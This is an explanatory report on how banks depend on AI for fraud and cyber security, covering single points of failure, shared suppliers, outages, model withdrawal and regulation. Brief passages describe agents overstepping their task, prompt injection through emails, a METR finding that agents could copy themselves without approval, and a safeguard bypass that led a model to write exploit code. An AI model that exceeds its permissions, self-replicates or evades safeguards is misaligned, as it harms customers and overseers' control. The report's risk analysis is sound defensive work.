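# Overreliance on AI in Bank Security: Single Points of Failure and the Governance of Automated Decisions

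## Which security decisions banks give to AI

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to protect customers' money and their own computers. Software scores card payments for signs of fraud, checks logins, monitors laptops and servers for malicious programs, and ranks software flaws by which ones engineers should repair first. Each task leads to a security decision, meaning a choice to allow, block, isolate, disconnect or change something to stop fraud or a cyber-attack. Software now makes many of these decisions faster than a person could read the case.

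A bank can let one AI system act without an employee's approval, since waiting for approval may make it too late to stop a theft. But when that system errs, it can lock out the bank's own customers. If other banks use the same system, their customers may be locked out at the same time.

### A card payment

Suppose a customer buys a £400 camera from an online shop. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the issuer has to answer while the customer waits. The request includes the amount, the time, the type of shop and its country, and often some details of the customer's device. The issuer's software adds the customer's record, such as typical spending and the number of payments on the card in the past hour. A model turns this information into a score that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

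The software then applies a rule that staff wrote to the score. It approves the payment if the score is below one threshold, refuses it if the score is above a higher one, and otherwise asks the customer to confirm the purchase in the bank's app. No employee looks at the payment before the software responds. Staff choose the model and set the thresholds beforehand, and analysts later review a queue of suspicious cases and unblock cards that the software blocked by mistake.

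The right threshold for refusing a payment depends on the costs of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the bank's loss if it lets a fraud through, and C the cost of refusing a genuine customer. Approving costs pL on average and refusing costs (1 − p)C, so refusing is cheaper when p is greater than C / (C + L). With invented figures of £200 for L and £10 for C, the bank should refuse any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds about 4.8%. Roughly 95 in 100 payments at that threshold are genuine. Someone at the bank has to choose C, which is hard because it must account for a traveller stranded without a working card as well as the bank's lost fee.

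### A malware alert

To catch malware, which is software written to do harm, banks install monitoring programs on their computers. These record what each program launches, which files it changes and which internet addresses it contacts. Suppose an employee opens a spreadsheet from an email, and the spreadsheet silently launches a second program that downloads a file from an address new to the bank. A model compares this sequence with patterns from past attacks and gives it a score. Depending on the bank's rules, the monitoring software may then stop the program, quarantine the file or isolate the computer from the rest of the network.

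People have more opportunity to intervene here than at the checkout. For a medium score, the software can leave the laptop running and alert an analyst, who reads the record, phones the employee and decides. For a high score, it can isolate the laptop at once and leave the analyst to reconnect it later. Isolating a laptop by mistake loses one employee an afternoon of work, but isolating a server that processes payments can stop a service for every customer.

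### Scoring models, advisers and agents

Both examples use an older kind of AI, machine learning models that produce scores. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole, noted in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that many such techniques have been established for a decade or more, and gave the example of lenders that use gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above £300? is the shop abroad?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their numbers. The result is only a score, which can block a transaction only through a rule that the bank attaches to it.

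Banks first used large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text, mainly to advise security staff. An analyst can give a model the record of a malware alert, and the model can summarize it in plain language and suggest isolating the affected laptop. The analyst still has to approve the action. How effective this check is depends on whether the analyst has the time and knowledge to disagree.

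An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and acts through software tools. Given the same alert, an agent might search the network records, find two more computers that contacted the same address, isolate all three and reset the employee's password. Each step builds on the one before, so a mistake in the search leads to a mistake in which computers it isolates. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, describes real-time fraud detection by agents in live contact centres as past the pilot stage and in production. techUK's members sell such systems, so the claim deserves some caution.

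What an AI agent can access depends more on its harness than on its model. Engineers use "harness" to mean the tools, workflows, data and controls around the model. Two banks can therefore buy the same model and give it very different powers. In September 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published papers on using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for cyber defence. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms told the regulators that the value they got from these models depended less on the model than on the technical and operational environment around it.

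### Wrong answers and missing answers

A false positive is a legitimate payment, user or program that the system wrongly treats as a threat, such as the refused camera purchase. A false negative is a real threat that the system lets pass, such as a thief's purchase. Because fraud is rare, even a good model produces many false positives. Suppose 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments (these figures are also invented). The model stops 900 frauds and misses 100, but it also flags 4,995 genuine payments, more than five for every fraud it catches.

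If the scoring service stops responding, the issuer's payment software still has to reply to the shop, so the bank must decide beforehand what that reply will be. A control that fails open lets every payment through, so shoppers notice nothing but fraud goes unchecked. One that fails closed blocks every payment, including legitimate ones. Many designs fall between the two, for instance by approving small payments under a few simple rules and refusing large ones until the service returns.

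A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole service. If a bank sends every card payment through one scoring service, has no second route, and blocks payments when scoring is unavailable (fails closed), that service is a single point of failure for card payments. If the bank instead allows payments when scoring is unavailable (fails open), they continue without the protection that scoring provides.

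Overreliance means depending on a system more than its reliability, or the means of replacing it, justifies. For example, a bank whose fraud model has performed well for years might let its simple rules go out of date and move its fraud analysts to other work. The model would be as accurate as before, but the bank could no longer operate for a day without it. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms often miss this kind of dependence because one department checks whether an AI system is accurate and fair while another plans for outages, and the two rarely share a register. A system can therefore pass every accuracy and fairness test even though the bank has no rehearsed way to replace it.

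### Three ways to fail

An AI security system can stop, it can keep running and decide wrongly, or it can act beyond its task.

An outage is the easiest of these failures to notice because scores stop arriving, alarms go off, and staff can measure its length in minutes. Most planning for disruption assumes this kind of failure, in which a service is either up or down.

An AI model can keep returning answers on time and in the expected format while the answers get worse, which Shelby calls silent degradation. This can happen because customers' behaviour has shifted away from the data on which the model was trained, or because a supplier has changed the model. Suppose such a change raises the share of genuine payments that a bank's fraud model flags from 0.5% to 5%. The bank would then wrongly flag about 50,000 of every million genuine payments, while its measures of speed and availability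 stayed normal. Complaints would soon reveal that error, but a rise in missed frauds could go unnoticed for longer, since the bank may learn of them only when customers dispute their statements. Shelby recommends that firms monitor the inputs and the accuracy of the scores as well as uptime, and decide in advance what level of error counts as a failure of the service. He supports the argument with a hypothetical lending model rather than measured incidents, but the mechanism applies just as well to fraud scores.

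Agents can act beyond their task, a danger that scoring models don't pose because they can only return a number. An agent told to contain malware on one laptop might disable a whole department's accounts if its permissions allow it. An attacker can also make an agent overstep by hiding instructions in an email it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Shelby points out that an autonomous component's errors spread faster than a person can intervene.

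Evidence on this kind of failure comes mostly from outside banking. In the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee cited a conclusion by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the leading agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means to install or copy themselves without approval, though not robustly. The November edition went further, stating that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. For banks themselves, the evidence is practitioners' judgement. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of firms and officials, record members' concern that agents may act across several systems on their own. Members also expected that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make failures coincide within and between firms,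 even where the firms use different models.

### How much banks have handed over

The best series of figures comes from surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, which cover insurers and other financial firms as well as banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Of the uses that firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it.

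The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and found that the share of firms using AI rose to 86% of 196 respondents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against reading too much into the rise, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Of the firms that responded in full, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents recommend an action and leave a person to decide and carry it out, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as initiating payments.

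None of these figures measures the share of fraud and cyber decisions that take effect without review, so they do not show that people still make nearly all security decisions. The 2% in the 2026 survey is the share of firms that have broadly autonomous agents. It excludes systems that are not agents, such as a scoring model that refuses a card payment before any employee reviews the refusal. The 2% from 2024 is the share of AI uses, not firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stood still. The 55% from 2024 is probably a better guide to how common automated decisions are, but it combines fraud controls with every other use of AI and is two years old.

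The evidence on security uses is less specific. The Bank of England, drawing on the 2024 survey, listed fighting financial crime among the leading near-term uses of AI. The UK government wrote in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that AI was already improving fraud detection. Worldwide, 81% of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were adopting AI at some level, and 40% of industry respondents described their adoption as advanced.

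Firms also expect case-by-case review to become less common. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at its late 2025 roundtables questioned whether a "human-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in each decision, would remain workable once agents spread. Several wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

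### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Frontier models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which gives banks less time to repair them. The July Bank of England report collected several examples from organisations with early access to such models. By 22 May 2026, the AI company Anthropic had used one model to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Models had also completed both of the simulated network attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses as its harder tests. Those simulations had no active defenders, so completing them does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

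Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but staff must then confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, work out which systems and services it affects, assign it to a team, fix it, test the fix and install it without breaking anything. The Bank of England observed that if AI helps attackers move faster, the delay from each manual step becomes riskier. This pushes banks to let software make decisions about their own systems that engineers used to make over days or weeks.

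A hurried repair can cause an outage even when the chain is automated. In the most favourable of the Financial Policy Committee's three scenarios, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but banks still have to patch continuously and at high volume, some fixes cause incidents, and firms may come to depend on a handful of frontier AI providers for their defence.

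## Finding and reducing dependence on shared suppliers

A bank's list of suppliers records the companies it pays, but its security may also depend on companies it has no contract with. A fraud tool from one firm can run on a second firm's computers, use a third firm's data and get its answers from a fourth firm's AI model. Concentration risk, which arises when many firms or many services within one firm depend on the same supplier, often lies with these indirect suppliers. To find it, staff have to trace every supplier that a security decision depends on, directly or indirectly.

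### Tracing a decision through its layers

When a bank refuses the £400 camera purchase, an AI model produces the score, and a security product, the software that applies the bank's thresholds, sends the refusal to the shop. Both may run in the cloud, on computers rented from a supplier over the internet. An identity service checks which employees and programs may log in, and data feeds supply facts that the bank does not hold, such as whether the customer's phone has appeared in earlier frauds.

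Suppose a bank checks card payments with one vendor's tool and transfers from its app with another's. The vendors compete with each other, and either tool can score both kinds of payment. The bank's plan therefore names each as the fallback for the other, a fallback being the method by which a service continues when its usual system is lost. The bank's engineers then ask both vendors what their products run on. In this invented case, the answers are:

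| Layer | Card tool | Transfer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Security product | Vendor A | Vendor B |
| AI model | A's own scoring model | B's own scoring model |
| Cloud | Region X of a large cloud | Region X, through a hosting company |
| Identity service | The bank's single staff login | The bank's single staff login |
| Data feed | Device records from firm D | Device records from firm D, through a reseller |

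The tools are separate only in the top two rows. If the cloud region fails, both stop scoring. If the identity service fails, both may go on scoring, but analysts can't log in to unblock a customer. An error in the device records would be harder to notice. If firm D began to mark every phone of a popular make as suspicious, both tools would still respond promptly but would refuse genuine payments. Each of these would be a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several systems fail at once.

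Let A and B stand for the two products with their models, C for the cloud region and D for the device records, and assume that neither tool works without C and D. The bank has a working fraud check only if C works, D works, and at least one of A and B works. The second tool therefore protects the bank against a fault in one vendor's product, but not against a failure of the cloud region or the device records. Reliability engineers call the smallest sets of failures that would stop a service minimal cut sets. Here these are C alone, D alone, and A together with B. C and D are single points of failure because each forms a set with only one member.

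Products from different vendors can also depend on the same AI model. A bank might buy one vendor's tool for summarizing malware alerts and another's for checking incoming email for signs of fraud. If both tools send text to the same frontier model, a change to that model can alter both products on the same day, even if neither vendor has released an update.

Asking vendors which suppliers they use won't uncover every dependence. Shelby notes that maps of AI dependencies are often incomplete because the AI comes inside a purchased product, or because a delivery team connects it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. Engineers can check a vendor's answers against network logs, which record the outside addresses a tool contacts, and can block those addresses one at a time in a test environment to see what stops working. Neither method shows what happens inside the vendor's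 own network, so the bank also needs a contract that requires the vendor to name its subcontractors and give notice when it changes them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted banks in Britain and Australia on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Other programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. One component of this software, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of the addresses the name should lead to, and another, the Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that the service keeps working if one fails.

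That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor, which had begun a routine clean-up, deleted the old plan as out of date, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Running three copies protected AWS against the breakdown of a machine, but not against a flaw in their shared logic that could only appear when more than one copy was running.

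The fault began at 11:48 pm Pacific time, which was 7:48 am in Britain. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, and customers could reach the DynamoDB database again within three hours. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 pm Pacific time, mostly because of secondary failures. The software that manages AWS's physical servers also relied on DynamoDB, and when the database came back, so many servers needed to re-register that their requests timed out and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. A separate Amazon status update gave 3:01 pm as the time when all services had returned.

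Finextra's *AWS outage hits UK banks' online services* reported that Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland lost online services in Britain. Customers of the Australian bank ANZ had trouble on and off for much of the day, according to Retail Banker International. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* also reported that the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed failed, so a firm that used AWS for nothing else could still have lost market data. In the United States, the payment app Venmo, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and the operators of the AI chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity reported disruption, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). A bank that ran its payments on AWS and planned to ask a chatbot for help in an emergency could have lost both. AWS's times describe its own services,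 so an individual bank may have been down for a shorter time.

AWS's account also shows how fallbacks can fail. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but for hours customers could not reliably start new ones, so a standby system that a bank launches only in an emergency would have failed in that region. Moving to another region would not have fully solved the problem, because some customers also had login errors outside Northern Virginia. At companies that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect, another AWS service, callers heard busy tones and some staff could not sign in. A bank that planned to have those staff phone customers about suspicious payments could have lost that fallback too.

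Even AWS's support desk locked out legitimate users. It had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass the system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses instead, and the support desk acted on them.

### Sorting dependencies

A large bank that traces its decisions in this way will probably find more shared parts than it can afford to duplicate. Shelby proposes a method for deciding which matter most. The method starts with important business services, the UK regulators' term for services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm lists every AI component needed, whether built in-house, bought as part of a product or accessed over the internet.

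The firm then rates each component on two scales. Criticality is the damage that losing the component would do to the service. Substitutability is the ease with which the firm could carry on without it, and here Shelby distinguishes three classes:

- A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in an acceptable time.
- It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, such as manual checks or fixed rules, within its impact tolerance, the maximum disruption that the firm has set as tolerable.
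- It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists.

Tier 1 components are highly critical and irreducible. They need the board's attention, a plan for losing the supplier, and engineering work to create an alternative. Tier 2 components are highly critical but have an alternative, which the firm mainly has to keep usable. Tier 3 components are irreducible but of low criticality. The firm can contain these, but it has to watch that nobody gradually builds something important on them. Tier 4 components are neither critical nor hard to replace, and need only ordinary monitoring.

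Shelby applies the method to transaction monitoring, which checks payments for signs of crime. A firm replaces its old rules engine, which applied fixed tests such as "flag any transfer above this amount to a new payee", with a machine learning model. The model's criticality is high because payments depend on it. If the firm has switched off the old engine and has no other fallback, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. If the firm keeps a current set of rules that it can run within its impact tolerance, the model is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its tier depends on a decision that an engineer might have made to save the cost of maintaining old software.

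Rating components one at a time can miss a shared dependence, as the two fraud tools in the table show. Each tool is rated Tier 2 because the other looks like a substitute, but one cloud failure would stop both. Shelby's last step partly addresses this by having the firm add up everything that depends on each supplier. In his example, one frontier model supports a customer assistant, some office tools and the reading of documents for new accounts. These uses may not be critical individually, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the model failed. A bank has to do the same for clouds, identity services and data feeds, including those it reaches only through a vendor.

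Shelby illustrates his proposed method with stylised cases rather than a trial in a real firm. No evidence yet shows that two teams would put the same component in the same tier, and they might well differ, because he leaves each firm to define "acceptable" effort and time. He suggests a numerical score for substitutability as future work. He also acknowledges that a firm can't see how many other firms share its suppliers, and that errors are much harder to monitor in a model that a supplier hosts and may change without notice. The second problem applies to most uses of frontier AI.

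### When a supplier withdraws a model

Shelby's ratings are based on what happens if a component is lost, which can occur without a fault. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter cited national security without giving specific details. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer's access to both models but kept its other models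 available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. This account comes from a company defending its own product. For a bank, however, access ended just as quickly whether or not the order was justified.

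The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after withdrawing it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported the return. Anthropic promised customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft only that access would follow as quickly as possible. Buying through a cloud company made these customers dependent on a second supplier, which could further delay their access.

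The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank that used Fable 5 to examine its code would have needed to test its tools again.

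Anthropic's two posts do not name any bank that lost a service. This is weak reassurance, because Fable 5 had been available for three days, hardly long enough for a bank to test a model and connect it to payments. Withdrawing a model that banks had built into their defences over a year could be much more disruptive.

The clearer loss was to defensive work. JPMorgan Chase was among the few large companies with early access to Mythos through Glasswing in April, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Επείγουσα προειδοποίηση Μπέσεντ*. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own restricted cyber models. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole, reported in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that access went first mainly to US institutions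 and then to a few other jurisdictions, but not to the EU. Both programmes later admitted some EU institutions, though not from every member state. The June order then effectively halted Glasswing. Access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

The ESRB takes the episode as evidence that European banks can't assume they will have the best defensive models when they need them. Of the leading AI providers that the financial sector uses, only Mistral, in France, has its headquarters in the EU. A foreign government could restrict access to protect its own security, or use access as leverage in a dispute. The ESRB considers it plausible that governments will extend the present controls, as they have with advanced chips. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial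 system* (2026), it announced that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, and called for the EU to build its own capacity.

The higher rating reflects both the threat of AI-assisted attacks and dependence on foreign suppliers, so it does not measure dependence alone. The June order also shows that location is only part of the problem, because US customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

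### Comparing the alternatives

A bank that wants an alternative to its main AI system can hire a second supplier, build its own model, run an open-weight model, or keep a set of simple rules. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Shelby recommends several of these measures but gives no costs or switching times, so the entries below are rough judgements.

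| Alternative | Main costs | Time to switch | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Another licence, and staff to test and tune both products | Minutes if both already score live cases; months if the bank has no contract | Cloud, identity service, data feeds, even the same underlying model |
| In-house model | Specialist staff, training data, independent checking | Minutes if it already runs in parallel; perhaps a year from nothing | Cloud, data feeds, open-source software |
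| Open-weight model | Powerful computers, and engineers to secure and update it | Hours if the bank has installed and tested it; otherwise weeks or months | Cloud or chips, and the model's flaws with its other users |
| Simple rules | Analysts' time to keep them current; more missed fraud or more false positives | Minutes if current; weeks if neglected | Payment data, and the software that carries out the decision |

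The alternatives suit different decisions. Simple rules can replace a model that scores card payments, but they can't explain a malware alert. An open-weight language model could, and a copy on the bank's own computers would keep working if the developer withdrew the model. The bank would still depend on the developer for improvements, and a government could still forbid the model's use.

How quickly a bank can switch suppliers depends mostly on work done beforehand. For example, a bank can't simply apply its existing thresholds to a second fraud supplier's scores, because 0.8 from one vendor's model may not mean the same chance of fraud as 0.8 from another's. It first has to convert each model's scores into probabilities by comparing them with the frauds discovered later. The bank can keep this conversion up to date by having the second model score a copy of live payments every day, without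 using those scores to decide any payments. Otherwise it has to do the work during the outage.

For language models, Shelby suggests placing a common interface between the bank's software and the supplier, so that engineers can replace the supplier without rewriting each application. Where the ability to switch suppliers matters, he also advises against using features that only one supplier offers. These measures shorten the technical work of switching, though staff would still have to check how the new model responds to the bank's instructions. If every security tool reaches its model through the same interface, that interface also belongs on the map as a possible single point of failure.

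An alternative also needs enough capacity. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, carried an average of 886,695 transfers a day in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that private alternatives exist but could not handle all the transactions. A backup fraud model that can score only a tenth of a bank's payments has the same problem, unless the bank has decided in advance which payments to send it.

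A fallback is worth its cost only if the bank expects to need it for long enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that maintaining simple rules costs £300,000 a year. A day with no fraud model costs the bank £2 million in fraud and refused payments, and the rules would reduce that to £500,000. The rules save £1.5 million per day of use, so they pay for themselves if the bank expects to be without its model for more than 4.8 hours in an average year. One outage as long as AWS's every three years would be just enough. The calculation holds only if the rules do not run on the cloud that has failed, and if staff can still operate them, which a bank can establish only by rehearsing.

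### What regulators can require of shared suppliers

A single bank has little power over a supplier the size of AWS, and it can't see which other banks use it. Authorities in the UK and the EU have therefore begun to oversee some suppliers directly. The UK calls such a supplier a critical third party, meaning that its failure could threaten the financial system.

In July 2026, the UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties, the companies through which AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve the market. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the FCA shares oversight of them with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks. This oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to UK finance, and banks remain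 responsible for managing their own suppliers.

The suppliers must follow rules on matters such as cyber security, their own supply chains, system changes and incident reporting. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, impose conditions on its services, or forbid it to serve financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A ban would be hard to use against a large cloud company, because imposing one suddenly would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, so censure and conditions are more credible threats.

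The EU acted earlier, under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). On 18 November 2025 its three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, designated 19 critical technology suppliers. They started from registers of financial firms' technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Suppliers had six weeks to object before the decision became final, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections by joint teams of European and national supervisors. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the initial staff at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier.

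Neither regime began with companies that specialise in AI or security. The UK's first four designated suppliers were all cloud and technology groups. They included Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, but no stand-alone developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and no specialist security vendors. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says the EU's 19 include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms. It mentions neither AI developers nor security vendors as a group. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argued that some suppliers outside the EU list could also meet the criteria, and noted that another global outage occurred on the day the authorities published the list. The authorities are to update it every year.

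On 17 November 2026 the UK Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock is an asset manager that also sells investment software, and Bloomberg supplies financial data, so neither is an AI developer or a security vendor. A bank that buys its malware protection or its AI model from a specialist should check whether that company is among the other three rather than assume that regulators oversee it. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that, after the July designations, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance expanded.

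Designating an AI developer would let regulators examine how it tests changes and require prompt incident reports, which would have been useful in an outage like AWS's. But it would not have let them make Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in London or Frankfurt against a US government order. To guard against that risk, a bank needs an alternative that the same order would not cover.

Oversight can also reveal dependencies that no single bank can see. From 18 March 2027, UK firms in scope will have to keep registers of their material supplier arrangements and submit them every year. The FCA expects the data to help identify further critical suppliers. The EU's experience suggests that these registers will not show every dependency. The ESRB warned that DORA's registers might miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and that some institutions do not have to keep a register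 at all. Two banks could file complete lists of their direct suppliers, with no name in common, and still rely on the same cloud region.

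## Estimating how one failure would spread across banks

Two banks that use the same cloud region can lose their fraud checks in the same hour. How much this matters depends on how often the region fails, how many banks use it, and what happens to customers and payments when they all lose their checks at once. Banks have little data on any of these for AI security systems, but a short calculation can show which deserve the most attention.

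### Ten banks, separately or together

Suppose that each of ten banks runs its own fraud-scoring system, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The expected total is 0.1 failures a month, or about one every ten months. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one bank doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the chance that five or more systems fail in the same month is about 0.000002%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case of exactly five failures, which has probability 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to pick five banks out of ten.

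If all ten banks instead buy from one supplier, whose better engineers keep the chance of failure down to 0.5% a month, the expected number of banks losing the system each month halves to 0.05. But every failure now affects all ten banks, so the chance of all ten losing the system together is 0.5% a month, or about once in 17 years.

Most real arrangements fall between these two. Reliability engineers describe them with the beta-factor model, which splits each system's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β of it, equal to βQ, comes from a common cause that stops every system at once, such as a cloud outage. The rest, (1 − β)Q, comes from faults peculiar to one system. If β is 10% in the example, the common cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring each month, and each bank has a further 0.9% chance of failing alone.

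| Arrangement | Expected failures a month | Chance that five or more fail in the same month |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, no common cause | 0.1 | 0.000002% |
| Separate systems, β = 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Separate systems, β = 50% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| One shared system | 0.05 | 0.5% |

A β of 10% barely changes the expected number of failures, but it makes a failure of five or more banks about 40,000 times as likely. A supervisor who tracked only the average number of outages would see no difference between the first two rows.

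The table also shows when a shared supplier is the safer choice. A shared system that fails with probability q takes down all the banks more often than separate systems would only if q is greater than βQ. With these figures, the two are equal when β is 50%. If a common cloud or data feed already causes more than half of the banks' failures, moving to the better supplier would therefore improve both measures, provided that the supplier doesn't depend on the same cloud or feed.

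When β is small, the choice between separate systems and a shared one depends on how harm grows with the number of banks that fail. Separate systems then produce about 0.1 single-bank failures a month, and the shared system produces 0.005 ten-bank failures. The shared system does more harm if losing ten banks at once is more than 20 times as bad as losing one. It would be ten times as bad if the harms simply added up. The true figure is probably higher, because a shopper whose card fails can usually pay with a card from another bank, unless that bank has failed too. Whether it is higher than 20 is a matter of judgement.

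A bank could try to estimate β from its own records by counting how many past failures had a cause that would also have stopped its fallback, but it probably has too few failures to do this reliably. If it reviewed 20 failures and found no common cause in any of them, β could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Since even a β of 10% makes such a large difference, tracing dependencies layer by layer is a better guide than counting incidents.

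The model also assumes that a common cause stops every system, which is often too pessimistic. The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted only some banks. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty security update crashed Windows computers, did not affect firms that used other products.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Banks can get the same wrong answers from their models at the same time, just as they can have outages at the same time. If ten banks use ten different models, and all ten mistake a new type of fraud for genuine purchases, the banks have gained little by choosing different suppliers.

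Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of language models make the same mistake, using the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On average, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

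Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is awkward for banks, which will want the most accurate models they can get.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since good models should agree on which applicants are weak. But if one bank's model wrongly flags a customer, other banks' models could make the same error.

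Software repair is closer to bank security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking the majority answer from five programs removes mistakes that only one or two of them make, but it achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. A bank that asks several models to write and check a patch may also gain less reliability than it expects.

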